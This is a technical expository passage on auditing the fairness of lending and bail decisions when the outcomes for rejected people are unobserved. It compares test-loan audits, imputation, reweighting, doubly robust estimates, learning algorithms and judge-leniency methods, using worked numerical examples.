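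The past records add no cost, but the guarantee requires an impossibly large number of them. The bound depends on the lowest acceptance rate among the four combinations of group and outcome. In the example this is 12%, for people in group B who would default. With the other constants in the formula set to 1, the bound exceeds 10^200 records. This number is sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller database may work in practice. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for a database of realistic size.

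### How different good and bad borrowers have to be

Proxy labels are useful only if good and bad borrowers look different. Exp-Audit's guarantee requires the parameters of the two distributions, θ₁ and θ₀, to satisfy

‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ ≥ √[ (48·max(L, b)·b + 3λ) / (4κb²) · ln(10·q_max / (q_min·ε)) ].

Here q_max is the share who would repay or the share who would default, whichever is larger. The constants κ and λ are lower and upper limits on the variance, L limits the size of the average features, and 1/b is the minimum distance between the true parameters and the edge of the permitted range. Das and colleagues call the condition mild because the distance it requires between the two distributions grows only with the square root of ln(1/ε), whereas separating them into clean clusters would require a distance that grows with 1/ε.

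The constants make it much stricter. If the features are normal with a variance of 1 and half of a group like B would repay, the expression before the logarithm is at least 12 for any L and b. For ε = 0.1 the logarithm is 4.6, so the average good borrower and the average bad borrower must be at least √(12 × 4.6) ≈ 7.4 standard deviations apart, which means the two distributions hardly overlap.

In real lending data, the scores of good and bad borrowers overlap a great deal. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. They trained a scoring model on ordinary accepted customers, using 2,409 features, and tested it on the random sample. The model correctly ranked a randomly chosen pair of one good and one bad borrower about 80% of the time. If each group's scores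 were normally distributed with equal variance, their means would be about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The best correction for the missing labels raised the 80% to only about 82%.

At a distance of 1.2, the most likely label is wrong for about 28% of people in a group where half would repay. These errors cancel because equally many go in each direction, but they wouldn't if one outcome were more common. In Monedo's random sample, 34% of borrowers repaid. If that is the true share and the distributions are known perfectly, Exp-Audit's proxy labels would give an estimate of about 26%, because the method gives doubtful cases the more common label.

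This could make equal TPRs look unequal. Suppose a lender accepts 60% of good borrowers in each of two groups, but 34% of people in one group and 50% in the other would repay. Exp-Audit would estimate the TPRs at about 79% and 60%. An auditor with γ and ε at 5 points would wrongly declare the lender unfair, and inspecting more people would not correct the error. Adding up the estimated probabilities of repayment, instead of assigning everyone a definite label, would avoid this particular error if the distributions were right.

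Das and colleagues point out that the auditor can check the condition after estimating the distributions, and go back to RS-Audit if the condition fails. This keeps the verdict reliable, but for a lender whose borrowers overlap as much as Monedo's, the auditor would always have to go back, and Exp-Audit would save nothing.

### The experiments with Exp-Audit

Das and colleagues tested Exp-Audit on artificial data that met the separation condition and on the Adult data, where they didn't enforce it. On both, Exp-Audit cost much less than RS-Audit, although RS-Audit's estimates of the gap were slightly more accurate.

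On the Adult data, both methods gave the right verdict in every run, which Das and colleagues take as a sign that Exp-Audit still works when its assumptions fail. One reason to doubt this is that they didn't give Exp-Audit the original features. They trained a neural network to predict income, using 70% of the data with everyone's true label, and gave Exp-Audit the ten numbers from the network's last hidden layer instead. This training tends to separate high earners from low earners. A lender couldn't prepare its data this way, because it has no labels for the people it rejected.

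Second, the verdicts were easy to get right. The five combinations of γ and ε put the dividing line at 65, 50, 5, 2.5 and 0.5 points. Any estimated gap between 5 and 50 points leads to the same five verdicts, so an estimate could be wrong by 10 points or more and still give the correct verdict for all five combinations.

On the artificial data, Exp-Audit was right in every run at six of the seven values of ε and wrong in every run at the other, ε = 0.25. RS-Audit was wrong in 80% of runs at ε = 0.25 and 20% at ε = 0.8. At ε = 0.25, the true gap was between zero and ε, so either verdict was acceptable under the audit's definition. The same kind of classifier counted as fair at ε = 0.5 and unfair at ε = 0.1, so a regulator's choice of ε can decide the verdict.

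The cost comparison is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers capped τ at 1,000 for RS-Audit and the number of inspected applicants at 20,000 for Exp-Audit to finish in reasonable time. The published formulas give values above both caps at every ε they tried. For example, at their δ of 0.01, RS-Audit's formula gives about 6,600 even for ε = 0.8.

Exp-Audit's cost stayed almost flat as ε fell, even when each inspection cost 0.5. According to the theorem, the cost of inspections should have grown in proportion to 1/ε², so the cap must have kept it flat. By its own formula, Exp-Audit should also have collected about 3,200 labels of each kind in step 3, and so cost more than an RS-Audit that stopped at 1,000. It cost less, so the code must have used smaller numbers than the theorem. The experiments show that a version of Exp-Audit can have a low cost on suitable data, but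 they don't show how much an audit with a guarantee would cost.

### Who would let an auditor override decisions

All three methods assume that the auditor can make a lender grant loans it has refused. Independent auditors often have far less power. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that many have limited access to the model and must rely on querying it. In their experiments on acceptance rates, auditors who saw only decisions needed more cases than those who also saw the model's scores. Querying a classifier shows what it would decide, which is enough for demographic parity and for Exp-Audit's simulated applicants, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

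Lenders sometimes override their rejections. For an experiment reported in *Expanding Credit Access* (2007), Karlan and Zinman arranged for a South African lender to approve some refused applicants at random. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a trial in which a digital lender in Nigeria automatically approved half of 46,937 new applicants, whatever their credit score. The first loans ranged from about $2.75 to $35.75. Monedo's random sample is a third example.

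These cases show that the idea is practical for small loans when the lender agrees, but none was a fairness audit by an outsider. If both groups repaid as seldom as Monedo's random sample, RS-Audit with τ = 1,000 would need outcomes for about 8,900 applicants, more than four times as many as Monedo approved at random. The Nigerian lender automatically approved about 23,000, which would be enough.

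The South African trial covered 787 rejected applicants whom the lender considered potentially creditworthy. According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, it left out anyone whom a loan officer judged egregiously uncreditworthy. The 787 were therefore probably safer borrowers than the lender's rejected applicants as a whole. An auditor who treated them as typical would overestimate how many good borrowers the lender turned away, and so underestimate its TPR.

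A lender that chose the test cases could also hide a gap between groups. The example lender could pick safe applicants from group A's rejections and risky ones from group B's. If half of those picked from A and a seventh of those picked from B repaid, the auditor would calculate a TPR of 0.706 for both groups, although the true TPRs are 0.828 for A and 0.48 for B. An auditor who checked only equal opportunity would miss the gap, but one who checked equalized odds would notice a problem because the FPRs would still differ. The auditor, or someone independent of the lender, therefore has to draw the test cases at random from all rejections.

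A regulator could require such an audit as a condition of a licence, or a lender could agree to one to defend itself against a complaint. The lender would then know about the audit, and could loosen its rule during it and tighten the rule afterwards. Das and colleagues assume a fixed classifier, and their guarantee covers only the classifier the auditor tested.

### Who pays when a test loan goes bad

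Like the experiments on exploration, the cost model counts only the lender's loss. The cost of 2,990 defaults would be the same in the model whether the debts were trivial or ruinous for the borrowers. The model also leaves out the benefit to the 1,450 people who repaid loans they would otherwise have been refused.

The audit would burden group B more than group A. In the example, 1,760 of the defaults would be in B and about 1,230 in A, because the lender rejects more people from B and so the audit tests more of them. The group with the lower chance of a loan would therefore also have most of the defaults needed to prove the disparity, while the people who benefit from a fairer rule would mostly be later applicants.

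The South African results suggest that test loans can help borrowers. Karlan and Zinman found that people who got credit were more likely to have work than those who didn't, and experienced less hunger and poverty. Borrowers also reported more stress. The loans appear to have made money for the lender, although J-PAL, a research centre that summarised the trial, notes that they were much less profitable than loans to more creditworthy customers.

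If test loans make a profit, Das and colleagues' model overstates what an audit costs a lender. But these applicants were close to the cutoff for approval, and their lender charged high interest. An audit needs the full range of rejected applicants, including those least likely to repay. In Monedo's random sample, 66% of borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the customers it had accepted in the usual way.

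An auditor could reduce the harm by making the test loans small, as the Nigerian lender did, though small loans give less reliable labels. The auditor could also forgive the debt of anyone who defaults, which would move the loss from the borrower to whoever pays for the audit. But if applicants knew about the forgiveness beforehand, some might choose not to repay, and the labels would no longer show what would have happened with an ordinary loan.

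The size of the test matters as much as its terms. For the example lender, 400 overrides across the two groups would be enough to show that the TPR gap is large. The case for overriding rejections is much weaker when the suspected gap is close to the legal limit, because the number of defaults rises with 1/ε² while the possible unfairness gets smaller.

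## Estimating fairness by predicting or reweighting the missing labels

An auditor who cannot make a lender grant test loans can still estimate whether rejected people would have repaid, using accepted people who resemble them. The two standard methods are to predict the missing labels and to give some accepted people more weight.

### Two routes to the same estimate

Imputation means filling in missing data with predictions. The auditor trains a model on accepted people, uses it to predict whether each rejected person would have repaid, and then computes the fairness measures as if the records were complete.

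Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) audits fairness using observed labels, with no predicted ones. It gives accepted people the same weights an exploring lender would use, so if the lender accepted applicants of a certain kind with probability π, each accepted person of that kind counts as 1/π people.

In the lender example, group B had 1,000 applicants. The lender gave loans to 300 of them, and 240 of those repaid. Suppose the records list each applicant as either strong or weak.

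| | Applicants | Accepted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 230 | 230 | 214 |
| Weak | 770 | 70 | 26 |

Of the 70 weak applicants who got a loan, 26 repaid, or 37%. Imputation applies this rate to the 700 rejected people, which gives 260 who would have repaid. With IPW, each accepted weak applicant counts as 11 people, because the lender accepted one in 11. The 26 repayments become 286, and the strong applicants add 214. Both methods give an estimate of 500 people in the group who would repay. The lender accepted 240 of them, so the estimated true positive rate (TPR) is 240/500, or 0.48.

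The results match exactly because there are only two kinds of applicant. With hundreds of features, hardly any two applicants are alike, so imputation depends on a model of repayment and IPW depends on a model of the lender's past decisions, and either model can be wrong.

Some versions of reject inference, the credit industry's form of imputation, would be useless in an audit. Kozodoi and colleagues describe one in which the lender scores rejected applicants with a model trained on accepted ones, then labels them by comparing the scores with a cut-off. If the lender used the same model and cut-off to reject them, it labels all of them as defaults. The measured TPR is then 1 in every group, so the measured gap disappears. Reject inference also did little to improve the scoring model for Monedo's loans. Kozodoi and colleagues found more promise in correcting the lender's evaluation of its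 model, and their results suggest that choosing an acceptance rate with the corrected evaluation could raise profit by about 8%.

### What both methods assume

The first assumption, called overlap, is that every kind of person the lender may reject also had some chance of acceptance. The second is that the lender had no unrecorded reason for its decisions that also predicts repayment, so accepted and rejected people with the same recorded features are equally likely to repay.

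Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, prove that imputation and weighting both give the correct average loss under these assumptions. They also cover evaluating a model before it is used on a new population, such as another hospital's patients. This requires a further weight for how common each kind of person is in the new population, and people with the same features must have the same chance of each outcome in both populations. They note that one can partly test overlap with data but can't directly test whether unrecorded reasons mattered.

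In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, staff reject applicants with a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt) although the scoring model recommends accepting them. Suppose the lender picked its 70 weak borrowers this way and the auditor's file doesn't list judgments. If only 20% of the 700 rejected people would have repaid, the true TPR is 240/380, or 0.63, but the auditor would still calculate 0.48.

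A lender is least likely to have unrecorded reasons for its decisions when it always follows the same scoring model and keeps all the model's inputs on file. But if that lender uses a fixed threshold, it accepts everyone above the threshold and no one below it, so overlap fails. IPW then has no accepted people it can reweight to represent applicants below the threshold. An imputation model can still make predictions for those applicants, but only by extending a pattern found among stronger applicants, and there are no recorded outcomes below the threshold to test whether the pattern holds there.

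Very small chances of acceptance make the estimate unstable, as they do for an exploring lender. If the lender had accepted only seven of the 770 weak applicants, each would count as 110 people. The estimated TPR would be 0.50 if two of the seven repaid and 0.40 if three did.

Loan officers who use their own judgment often accept one applicant and reject another with the same recorded features. This looks like overlap, but the officers may be acting on information that isn't in the records. A lender can be sure of meeting both assumptions if it accepts some people at random from every part of the range and records the probabilities it used.

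If the labelled people were a random sample of everyone, no correction would be needed. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) presents an audit for biomedical data with few labels and many unlabelled cases. It notes that the audit would need inverse probability weighting (IPW) or a similar adjustment if the chance of having a label depended on recorded features.

### Using both models at once

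A doubly robust estimate combines prediction and reweighting, and is correct if either model is correct. It starts with predictions for everyone and corrects them using the errors among accepted people.

Suppose the repayment model wrongly predicts that 50% of weak applicants would repay. Imputation alone would put group B's TPR at 240/590, or 0.41. The doubly robust estimate starts with the model's prediction of 385 repayments among the 770 weak applicants, then corrects it using the 70 who received a loan. The model predicted 35 repayments among those 70, but there were 26. Multiplying the excess of 9 by the weight of 11 gives 99, and subtracting this from 385 gives 286, which is correct. If instead the weight were wrong but the model correctly predicted 37%, there would be no error to multiply, and the estimate would again be 286.

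Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, applied this technique to TPRs, false positive rates and fairness measures. They studied a child welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls to investigate. A risk score should predict what would happen without an investigation, but the records show this only for families that staff didn't investigate. Testing the score only on those families can mislead, because staff more often investigate families with a history of abuse, who also have more information on file. The researchers found that existing fairness corrections, which use the recorded outcomes, could widen the gap in the outcomes that would have followed without an investigation.

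When both models are slightly wrong, their errors are multiplied together, so the combined error is much smaller than either. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) uses doubly robust estimates to adjust a risk score so that it satisfies equalized odds. In its simulations, the models' errors shrank only a little faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of people, yet the remaining unfairness shrank like 1/√n. For 10,000 people, these rates are 10% and 1%, ignoring constants.

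Liu and colleagues use IPW to estimate the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that any classifier could achieve. Their method includes a test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, which could matter in a disparate impact case. None of these estimators solves the problem of unrecorded reasons, because those reasons make both models wrong.

### How prediction errors change the measured gap

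In their paper on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in imputed labels affect a measured gap. For group a, let r_a be the rejection rate and ε_a the average prediction error among rejected people, which is positive if the model predicts too many repayments. Accepted people keep their real labels, so only the rejected share r_a contributes any error:

measured share who would repay = true share + r_a ε_a.

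Subtracting one group from the other gives the result for qualification parity, which compares the shares who would repay:

measured gap = true gap + (r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀).

The example lender rejects 40% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose the model's predictions are 10 percentage points too high for rejected people in A and 10 points too low for those in B. The measured gap is then off by 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11. These errors affect other measures differently.

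| Gap (A minus B) | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Share who would repay | 0.58 − 0.50 = 0.08 | 0.62 − 0.43 = 0.19 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 − 0.68 = 0.10 | 0.74 − 0.75 = −0.01 |
| TPR | 0.828 − 0.48 = 0.348 | 0.774 − 0.558 = 0.216 |

The 0.11 shift in accuracy has the opposite sign, because each extra predicted repayment makes a rejection count as a mistake. An auditor would see almost no accuracy gap when the true gap is 10 points. The measured TPR equals the true TPR times the true share who would repay, divided by the measured share.

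Equal prediction errors in both groups distort the measured gap between them when their rejection rates differ. If the predictions were 10 points too high in both groups, the measured gap in the share who would repay would be 3 points too low.

The formulas depend only on each group's average error, so a model can be wrong about many individuals and still give the right gap. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore draw each missing label at random, with the model's predicted probability. If the model gives each of 700 people a 37% chance of repaying, about 260 of them get the label "would repay". Exp-Audit's proxy labels use the more likely outcome instead, so all 700 would count as defaults.

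A learner trained to reduce the measured fairness gap could do so without treating anyone more fairly, because its decisions determine who is rejected and therefore which predicted labels are used to measure the gap.

### A learner that limits its own prediction errors

Valdrighi and colleagues designed the SELLF algorithm to prevent this. It builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that improves a decision rule in small steps, and repeats the following cycle.

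1. It makes randomised decisions and records the labels of accepted people.
2. It draws labels for rejected people from its prediction model and measures the gap.
3. It retrains the prediction model on people accepted in this and earlier rounds, giving more weight to those who resemble rejected people.
4. It updates the decision rule to earn more reward, with one penalty if the measured gap exceeds half the permitted gap and another if the weights are large.

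Each weight reflects how common a kind of applicant is among rejected people relative to accepted people. SELLF calculates the weights from the chance that at least one of its past rules would have accepted that kind of person. If each of ten rules gives a 5% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, so the weights are much smaller than with one rule. The second penalty encourages the learner to accept more people from groups whose rejected members differ greatly from anyone it has accepted.

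Without that penalty, the largest weight in a lending simulation rose above 150 for the disadvantaged group and to about 10 for the other. A moderate penalty led to the smallest true accuracy gap. Doubling that penalty made the learner accept too many people and led to the largest gap.

The theory behind SELLF bounds the prediction error on rejected people by the weighted errors on accepted people plus a margin for sampling error. The measured gap can be at most half the permitted gap, so the two groups' error bounds, each multiplied by that group's rejection rate, must add up to no more than the other half. With a permitted gap of 5 points, the example's rejection rates and a linear model with ten features, the published formula requires more than 40 million accepted applicants per group, even if accepted and rejected people have identical features.

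The proof also uses an upper bound on the signed error as if it bounded the error's size, so a model that greatly underestimates repayment could pass. Applying the same bound to underestimates would fix this.

### What SELLF achieved in simulations

The researchers tested SELLF in the simulated lending market where POCAR had left a large TPR gap. They also tested it in two simulations based on real data, one of bail decisions using the COMPAS records and one of admission to a preparatory course using data from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam. Decisions changed people's features over time. In the lending setting, the lender started with 1,000, gained 0.2 from each repaid loan and lost 0.8 on each default. The limit on the gap was 0.05 throughout.

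They compared it with POCAR and three other methods that used only accepted people's labels, and with an "oracle" version of POCAR that was given the true gap. They also tried a version of SELLF that rejects anyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, which breaks overlap.

| Method | Lending: TPR gap | Lending: final reward | Bail: accuracy gap | School: qualification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
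| Four methods without full labels | 0.30 to 0.41 | 1,625 to 1,630 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| Oracle | 0.05 | 1,157 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| SELLF with a cut-off | 0.05 | 1,326 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

SELLF nearly eliminated the TPR gap in lending, but the lender earned about 60% less than with the methods that left the gap open (246 versus about 625, after subtracting the starting 1,000). It still earned more with SELLF than with the oracle, partly because SELLF accepted riskier applicants.

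In the school setting, no method, including the oracle, reached the 0.05 target. The share of each group that would pass the exam depends mainly on the students' starting position, which admission decisions change only slowly. When the researchers required equal TPR instead, SELLF reached 0.04, but FOCOPS, one of the four methods without full labels, reached 0.05 with a higher reward (1,212 against 1,161).

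Other results are less favourable to SELLF. In lending with accuracy parity, its gap was 0.07, compared with 0.04 for plain PPO, which has no fairness requirement. Accurate lending is also profitable, so training PPO for profit already encouraged accuracy for both groups, while SELLF accepted more people who defaulted. In the bail setting with equal TPR, FOCOPS and the cut-off version of SELLF both eliminated the gap by releasing nobody.

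The researchers trained each algorithm only once and ran the trained version ten times, so the reported variation doesn't show how much the results depend on the training run. The simulations also rule out any unrecorded factor that affects both decisions and outcomes. They show that SELLF can work when no such factor exists, but a real lender couldn't confirm that from its own records.

### Pseudo-labels for patients who were never tested

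Hospitals often record untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less often, a model trained on these records will underestimate how often that group is ill. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) addresses this with expectation maximisation, which alternates between guessing missing data and refitting a model to the guesses.

Their algorithm, DCEM, first trains one model on tested patients to predict illness and another on all patients to predict who gets tested. It then repeats two steps:

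1. Each untested patient gets a pseudo-label, which is the current estimate of the chance that they are ill. Tested patients keep their results.
2. The algorithm retrains the illness model on these labels, with an extra term that lowers the estimate for untested patients, most strongly for those whom doctors would usually test.

For example, if an untested patient's pseudo-label is 40%, fitting that patient alone would lower the estimate to about 39% if the chance of testing was 10%, and to about 30% if it was 90%. This is meant to offset the advantage of groups that doctors test more often. Where the chance of testing is zero, the extra term leaves the pseudo-label unchanged, so DCEM also needs overlap. Chang and Wiens chose DCEM over IPW because doctors often follow sharp rules about whom to test, which leave some patients with almost no chance of a test and make IPW's weights enormous.

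They measured fairness by the area between the two groups' ROC curves, which plot the TPR against the false positive rate at every threshold. This area, the ROC gap, is zero if the groups have the same TPR at each false positive rate. The main simulation used 20,000 people each for training, validation and testing, and one group was half as likely to be ill as the other but twice as likely to be tested. DCEM had a median ROC gap of 0.030, compared with 0.034 for the next best method. It gave the ill person the higher score in 78.7% of pairs of one ill and one healthy person, compared with 81.5% for a model trained only on tested people and 65.7% for one that treated untested people as healthy.

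They also used hospital records of 5,301 patients to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About 90% of them had been tested, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true. They then hid some of these outcomes using simulated testing rules. DCEM ranked 62.0% of pairs correctly, close to the 63.3% of a model trained on every label. Its ROC gap was 0.105, and three of the eight comparison methods had smaller gaps, although one of these three ranked only 34.2% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance.

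These results concern rankings, but an audit by imputation needs predictions that are right on average for untested or rejected people. DCEM's formula counts a positive test result twice and a negative one once. If everyone with certain features were tested and 40% were ill, the formula would predict 57%. The double counting doesn't change how DCEM ranks such groups, but an auditor would have to recalibrate the probabilities before using them to fill in labels.

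DCEM also assumes that, among people with the same features, group membership affects testing but not illness. The equivalent assumption fails in the FICO data that Valdrighi and colleagues used, where Black borrowers repaid slightly less often than white borrowers with the same score. Pseudo-labels that ignored group would overestimate repayment for Black borrowers and underestimate it for white borrowers, and with unequal rejection rates these errors would distort the measured gap.

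### When decisions also change the population

A model that corrects for missing labels today may be wrong once people have reacted to the lender's decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues' paper on performative prediction compares several corrections in this situation. The simulated population was 12% Black and 88% white, with credit scores from the FICO data. After each round, scores rose for people with more than a 50% chance of repaying and fell for the others, and they changed more for people the model rated highly. The lender accepted anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 50%, so overlap failed in every round.

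The doubly robust method performed badly, with very large losses and a wide gap in acceptance rates. The researchers suggest that the fixed threshold caused this. It made every real acceptance probability 0 or 1, so they had to use the model's predicted chance of repayment instead. The failure is therefore a reason to avoid using the method with a threshold, but it is only weak evidence of how the method would perform for a lender that randomises acceptance.

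DCEM did better. Its losses matched those of retraining with every label when the population reacted more strongly, although its model stayed further from the stable one that full labels would have produced. The paper's own method, which uses a pessimistic range instead of a single prediction for each rejected person, came closest to the stable model, with an average distance of 0.212 between the two models' parameters.

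To set the ranges, the lender needs a limit on how much similar applicants differ. The true limit in the simulation was 0.15. A cautious upper estimate of it was 0.287 with 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and still 0.207 with 10,000. Using the estimate of 0.287 raised the distance to 0.363 but increased the loss by only 0.001, so a lender could get nearly the same performance from a fairly rough estimate, at least in this setting.

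The paper doesn't test whether any of these methods recovers a gap in error rates, but ranges as narrow as those in the simulation, about 8 points on average, could be used to estimate one. If an auditor knew, to within 4 points either way, the share of rejected people in each group who would repay, the example lender's TPR would be between 0.805 and 0.851 in group A and between 0.455 and 0.508 in group B. The gap would be between 30 and 40 points, enough to find the lender unfair under a limit of 5 or 10 points.

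## Audits when the reason for missing labels is unknown

Suppose a loan officer turns away applicants who mention in an interview that they may soon lose their jobs, and the bank's files don't record this. Predicting the missing labels or reweighting the observed ones then gives the wrong answer, and more records of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. The auditor can still compare officers who treat similar applicants differently, or work out how much the unrecorded information would have to matter to change the audit's conclusion.

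### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In many courts, chance largely determines which judge hears a bail case, so each judge sees about the same mix of defendants, even in traits that the files don't record. A lenient judge's records therefore contain outcomes for some of the kinds of people whom a strict judge would detain.

In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. An algorithm picks the 20 people with the highest predicted risk among the lenient judge's 90, and the analyst treats them as detained. That leaves 70 people with known outcomes. If fewer of them commit misconduct than the strict judge's 70, the algorithm has done better at the same release rate. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple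 Decision-makers* (2023), this method showed that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

Under contraction, the algorithm can never release the ten people the lenient judge detained. The resulting estimate is therefore only one of the values that the data allow, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* points out. Contraction also compares only overall misconduct, so it doesn't measure error rates in different groups.

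*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes another approach, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, which assumes a bad outcome for anyone whom several decision-makers would consistently reject. This assumption is risky in a fairness audit. If all the loan officers share a prejudice against one group, they will consistently reject its members, and the method will label those people as defaulters even if they would have repaid.

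### Racial gaps in New York bail decisions

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used differences in judges' leniency to compare error rates between groups. They studied 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges decided between November 2008 and November 2013. The bad outcome, misconduct, meant missing a court date or being rearrested before the case ended. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants.

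The judges released 56.3% of white defendants who then had a good outcome and 20.4% who had a bad one. The figures for Black defendants were 46.4% and 23.1%. If μ is the share of a group who would commit misconduct if everyone were released, then

TPR = 0.563 / (1 − μ) and FPR = 0.204 / μ for white defendants,

TPR = 0.464 / (1 − μ) and FPR = 0.231 / μ for Black defendants.

As with a lender, each group has a single unknown, which here is the misconduct rate if everyone were released. A judge who released everybody would reveal it, because that judge's defendants would be typical of all defendants and their outcomes would all be observed. New York had no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released. Misconduct tended to rise with leniency, as expected if lenient judges release riskier people. They fitted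 a line or curve to these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

They then combined the TPR and FPR gaps (white minus Black) into one number, weighting the TPR gap by the share of all defendants who would have good outcomes and the FPR gap by the share who would have bad outcomes. The TPR and FPR gaps in the table below are approximate because they come from the unadjusted release rates above. The combined gap is the published figure, which adjusts for the courtroom and the time of the hearing.

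| Curve | μ, white | μ, Black | TPR gap | FPR gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 7.7 points | 2.6 points | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic | 31.9% | 39.4% | 6.1 points | 5.3 points | 5.4 points |
| Local line, fitted mainly to lenient judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 3.8 points | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |

After the same adjustment, the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants was 6.8 percentage points. When Arnold and colleagues compared defendants with the same potential for misconduct, 62% to 79% of that gap remained. By their lowest estimate, 87% of judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same potential, and the gap was larger among strict judges.

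The choice of curve changes the combined gap only moderately, but the TPR gap doubles between the local line and the straight line. A regulator that allowed a TPR gap of 5 points would reach opposite verdicts using two curves that fit most of the data about equally well. The method is therefore better at showing that judges treated Black defendants worse overall than at measuring equal opportunity alone.

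That overall finding doesn't depend on a curve. If a judge releases 90% of the defendants in a group, the other 10% can change the group's misconduct rate by at most 10 points. Using release rates of 90%, Arnold and colleagues put the combined gap between 4 and 7 points. With release rates of 80%, the range is 2 to 9 points. They also calculated that if 34.6% of white defendants would commit misconduct, the figure for Black defendants would have to be 51.6% to remove the gap. That is a difference of 17 points, and their largest estimate of the difference was 9 points.

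### What the leniency method assumes

The judges must receive similar cases. In New York, a rotating schedule assigned judges to shifts, and most defendants saw a judge soon after arrest, so neither side could easily choose one. Arnold and colleagues found little relation between a judge's leniency and the recorded features of that judge's defendants. Applicants may differ more from one loan officer to another, because people choose which branch to visit and a bank may send difficult cases to senior staff.

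The analysis also assumes that judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. But a judge can also set bail, and the defendant must then raise the money, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes. When Arnold and colleagues repeated their analysis with release without bail as the positive decision, the adjusted gap was 5.8 points, of which 3.2 remained among people with the same potential for misconduct.

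The recorded outcome also only approximates the outcome that matters. If the police are more likely to rearrest a Black defendant than a white one who has done the same thing, the records overstate misconduct by Black defendants, and the true gap is larger than the estimate. Counting only missed court dates, which depend less on the police, gave similar results.

The assumption about the curve is the hardest to check. Arnold and colleagues tried their method on a quantity they could calculate for everyone, the misconduct rate that the recorded features predict. Extending the curves gave nearly the right averages. This is encouraging, but the test can't cover the unrecorded facts, which are the reason for using the method.

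Extrapolating from the most lenient decision-makers would work less well for most lenders. New York's judges released 73% of defendants on average, and several released a high share of white or Black defendants. If a bank's most generous officer accepts 60% of applicants, the curve has to extend 40 percentage points beyond the data. Without the curve, the audit can only place the repayment rate among all applicants within a range 40 points wide. A bank that applies one automated threshold has no lenient officers whose decisions the method could use.

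### Using judges' records to audit an algorithm

Records from lenient judges can also show how an algorithm would treat the people they released. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found that a bail algorithm recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in the algorithm's recommendations, although race was not in the training data.

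In later work, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced such gaps to the algorithm's inputs. They considered risk scores that are weighted sums, which are common in bail decisions. For people with the same outcome,

gap in scores = sum over inputs of (weight of the input × gap in the input).

Suppose each past conviction adds 3 points to a risk score. If Black defendants average half a conviction more than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, perhaps because of past policing, their scores will average 1.5 points higher for this reason alone. To correct this, the researchers subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's count before fitting the model, and make the corresponding adjustment to every other input. The missing outcomes affect the correction only through a few averages and correlations, which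 the researchers estimate by extending curves across judges as before.

In the New York data, a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential. The adjusted model removed this gap and had a 12.1% lower mean squared error. It was more accurate because it corrected for the missing outcomes, whereas the conventional model had learned only from released defendants. The accuracy gain is also an estimate that depends on the curves, because nobody saw what the detained defendants would have done if released. Arnold and colleagues warn that a court might treat the adjustment as illegal because it uses race explicitly, even though it removes a disparity.

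### How much the hidden information would have to matter

When cases aren't assigned by chance, an auditor can assume a limit on how much rejected people differ from accepted people with the same recorded features. Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy develop this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. Under one of their limits, rejected people are at most Γ times as likely to default as similar accepted people. Setting both Γ and a matching lower limit to 1 assumes that decisions didn't depend on unrecorded factors that help predict default.

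In the lender example, 44 (63%) of the 70 weak applicants from group B who got loans defaulted. Suppose the auditor assumes that the 700 rejected applicants are between 1 and 1.25 times as likely to default as those 70. Their default rate is then between 63% and 79%, so between 150 and 260 of them would have repaid, and group B's TPR is between 0.48 and 0.62.

Suppose also that 75% of accepted applicants who resemble group A's 400 rejected people defaulted. With the same limit, between 25 and 100 of the 400 would have repaid, so group A's TPR is between 0.83 and 0.95 and the TPR gap is between 21 and 47 points. The lender would fail an equal opportunity test that allows a gap of 5 or 10 points, even if its officers had relied on hidden information of this strength.

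The auditor can also calculate how strong hidden information would have to be to explain the gap. Here, the gap could disappear only if rejected applicants from group B were at least 1.48 times as likely to default as similar accepted ones. This threshold of 1.48 is called a breakdown value. Hidden information nearly always exists, so the debate can then focus on whether it could have been that strong.

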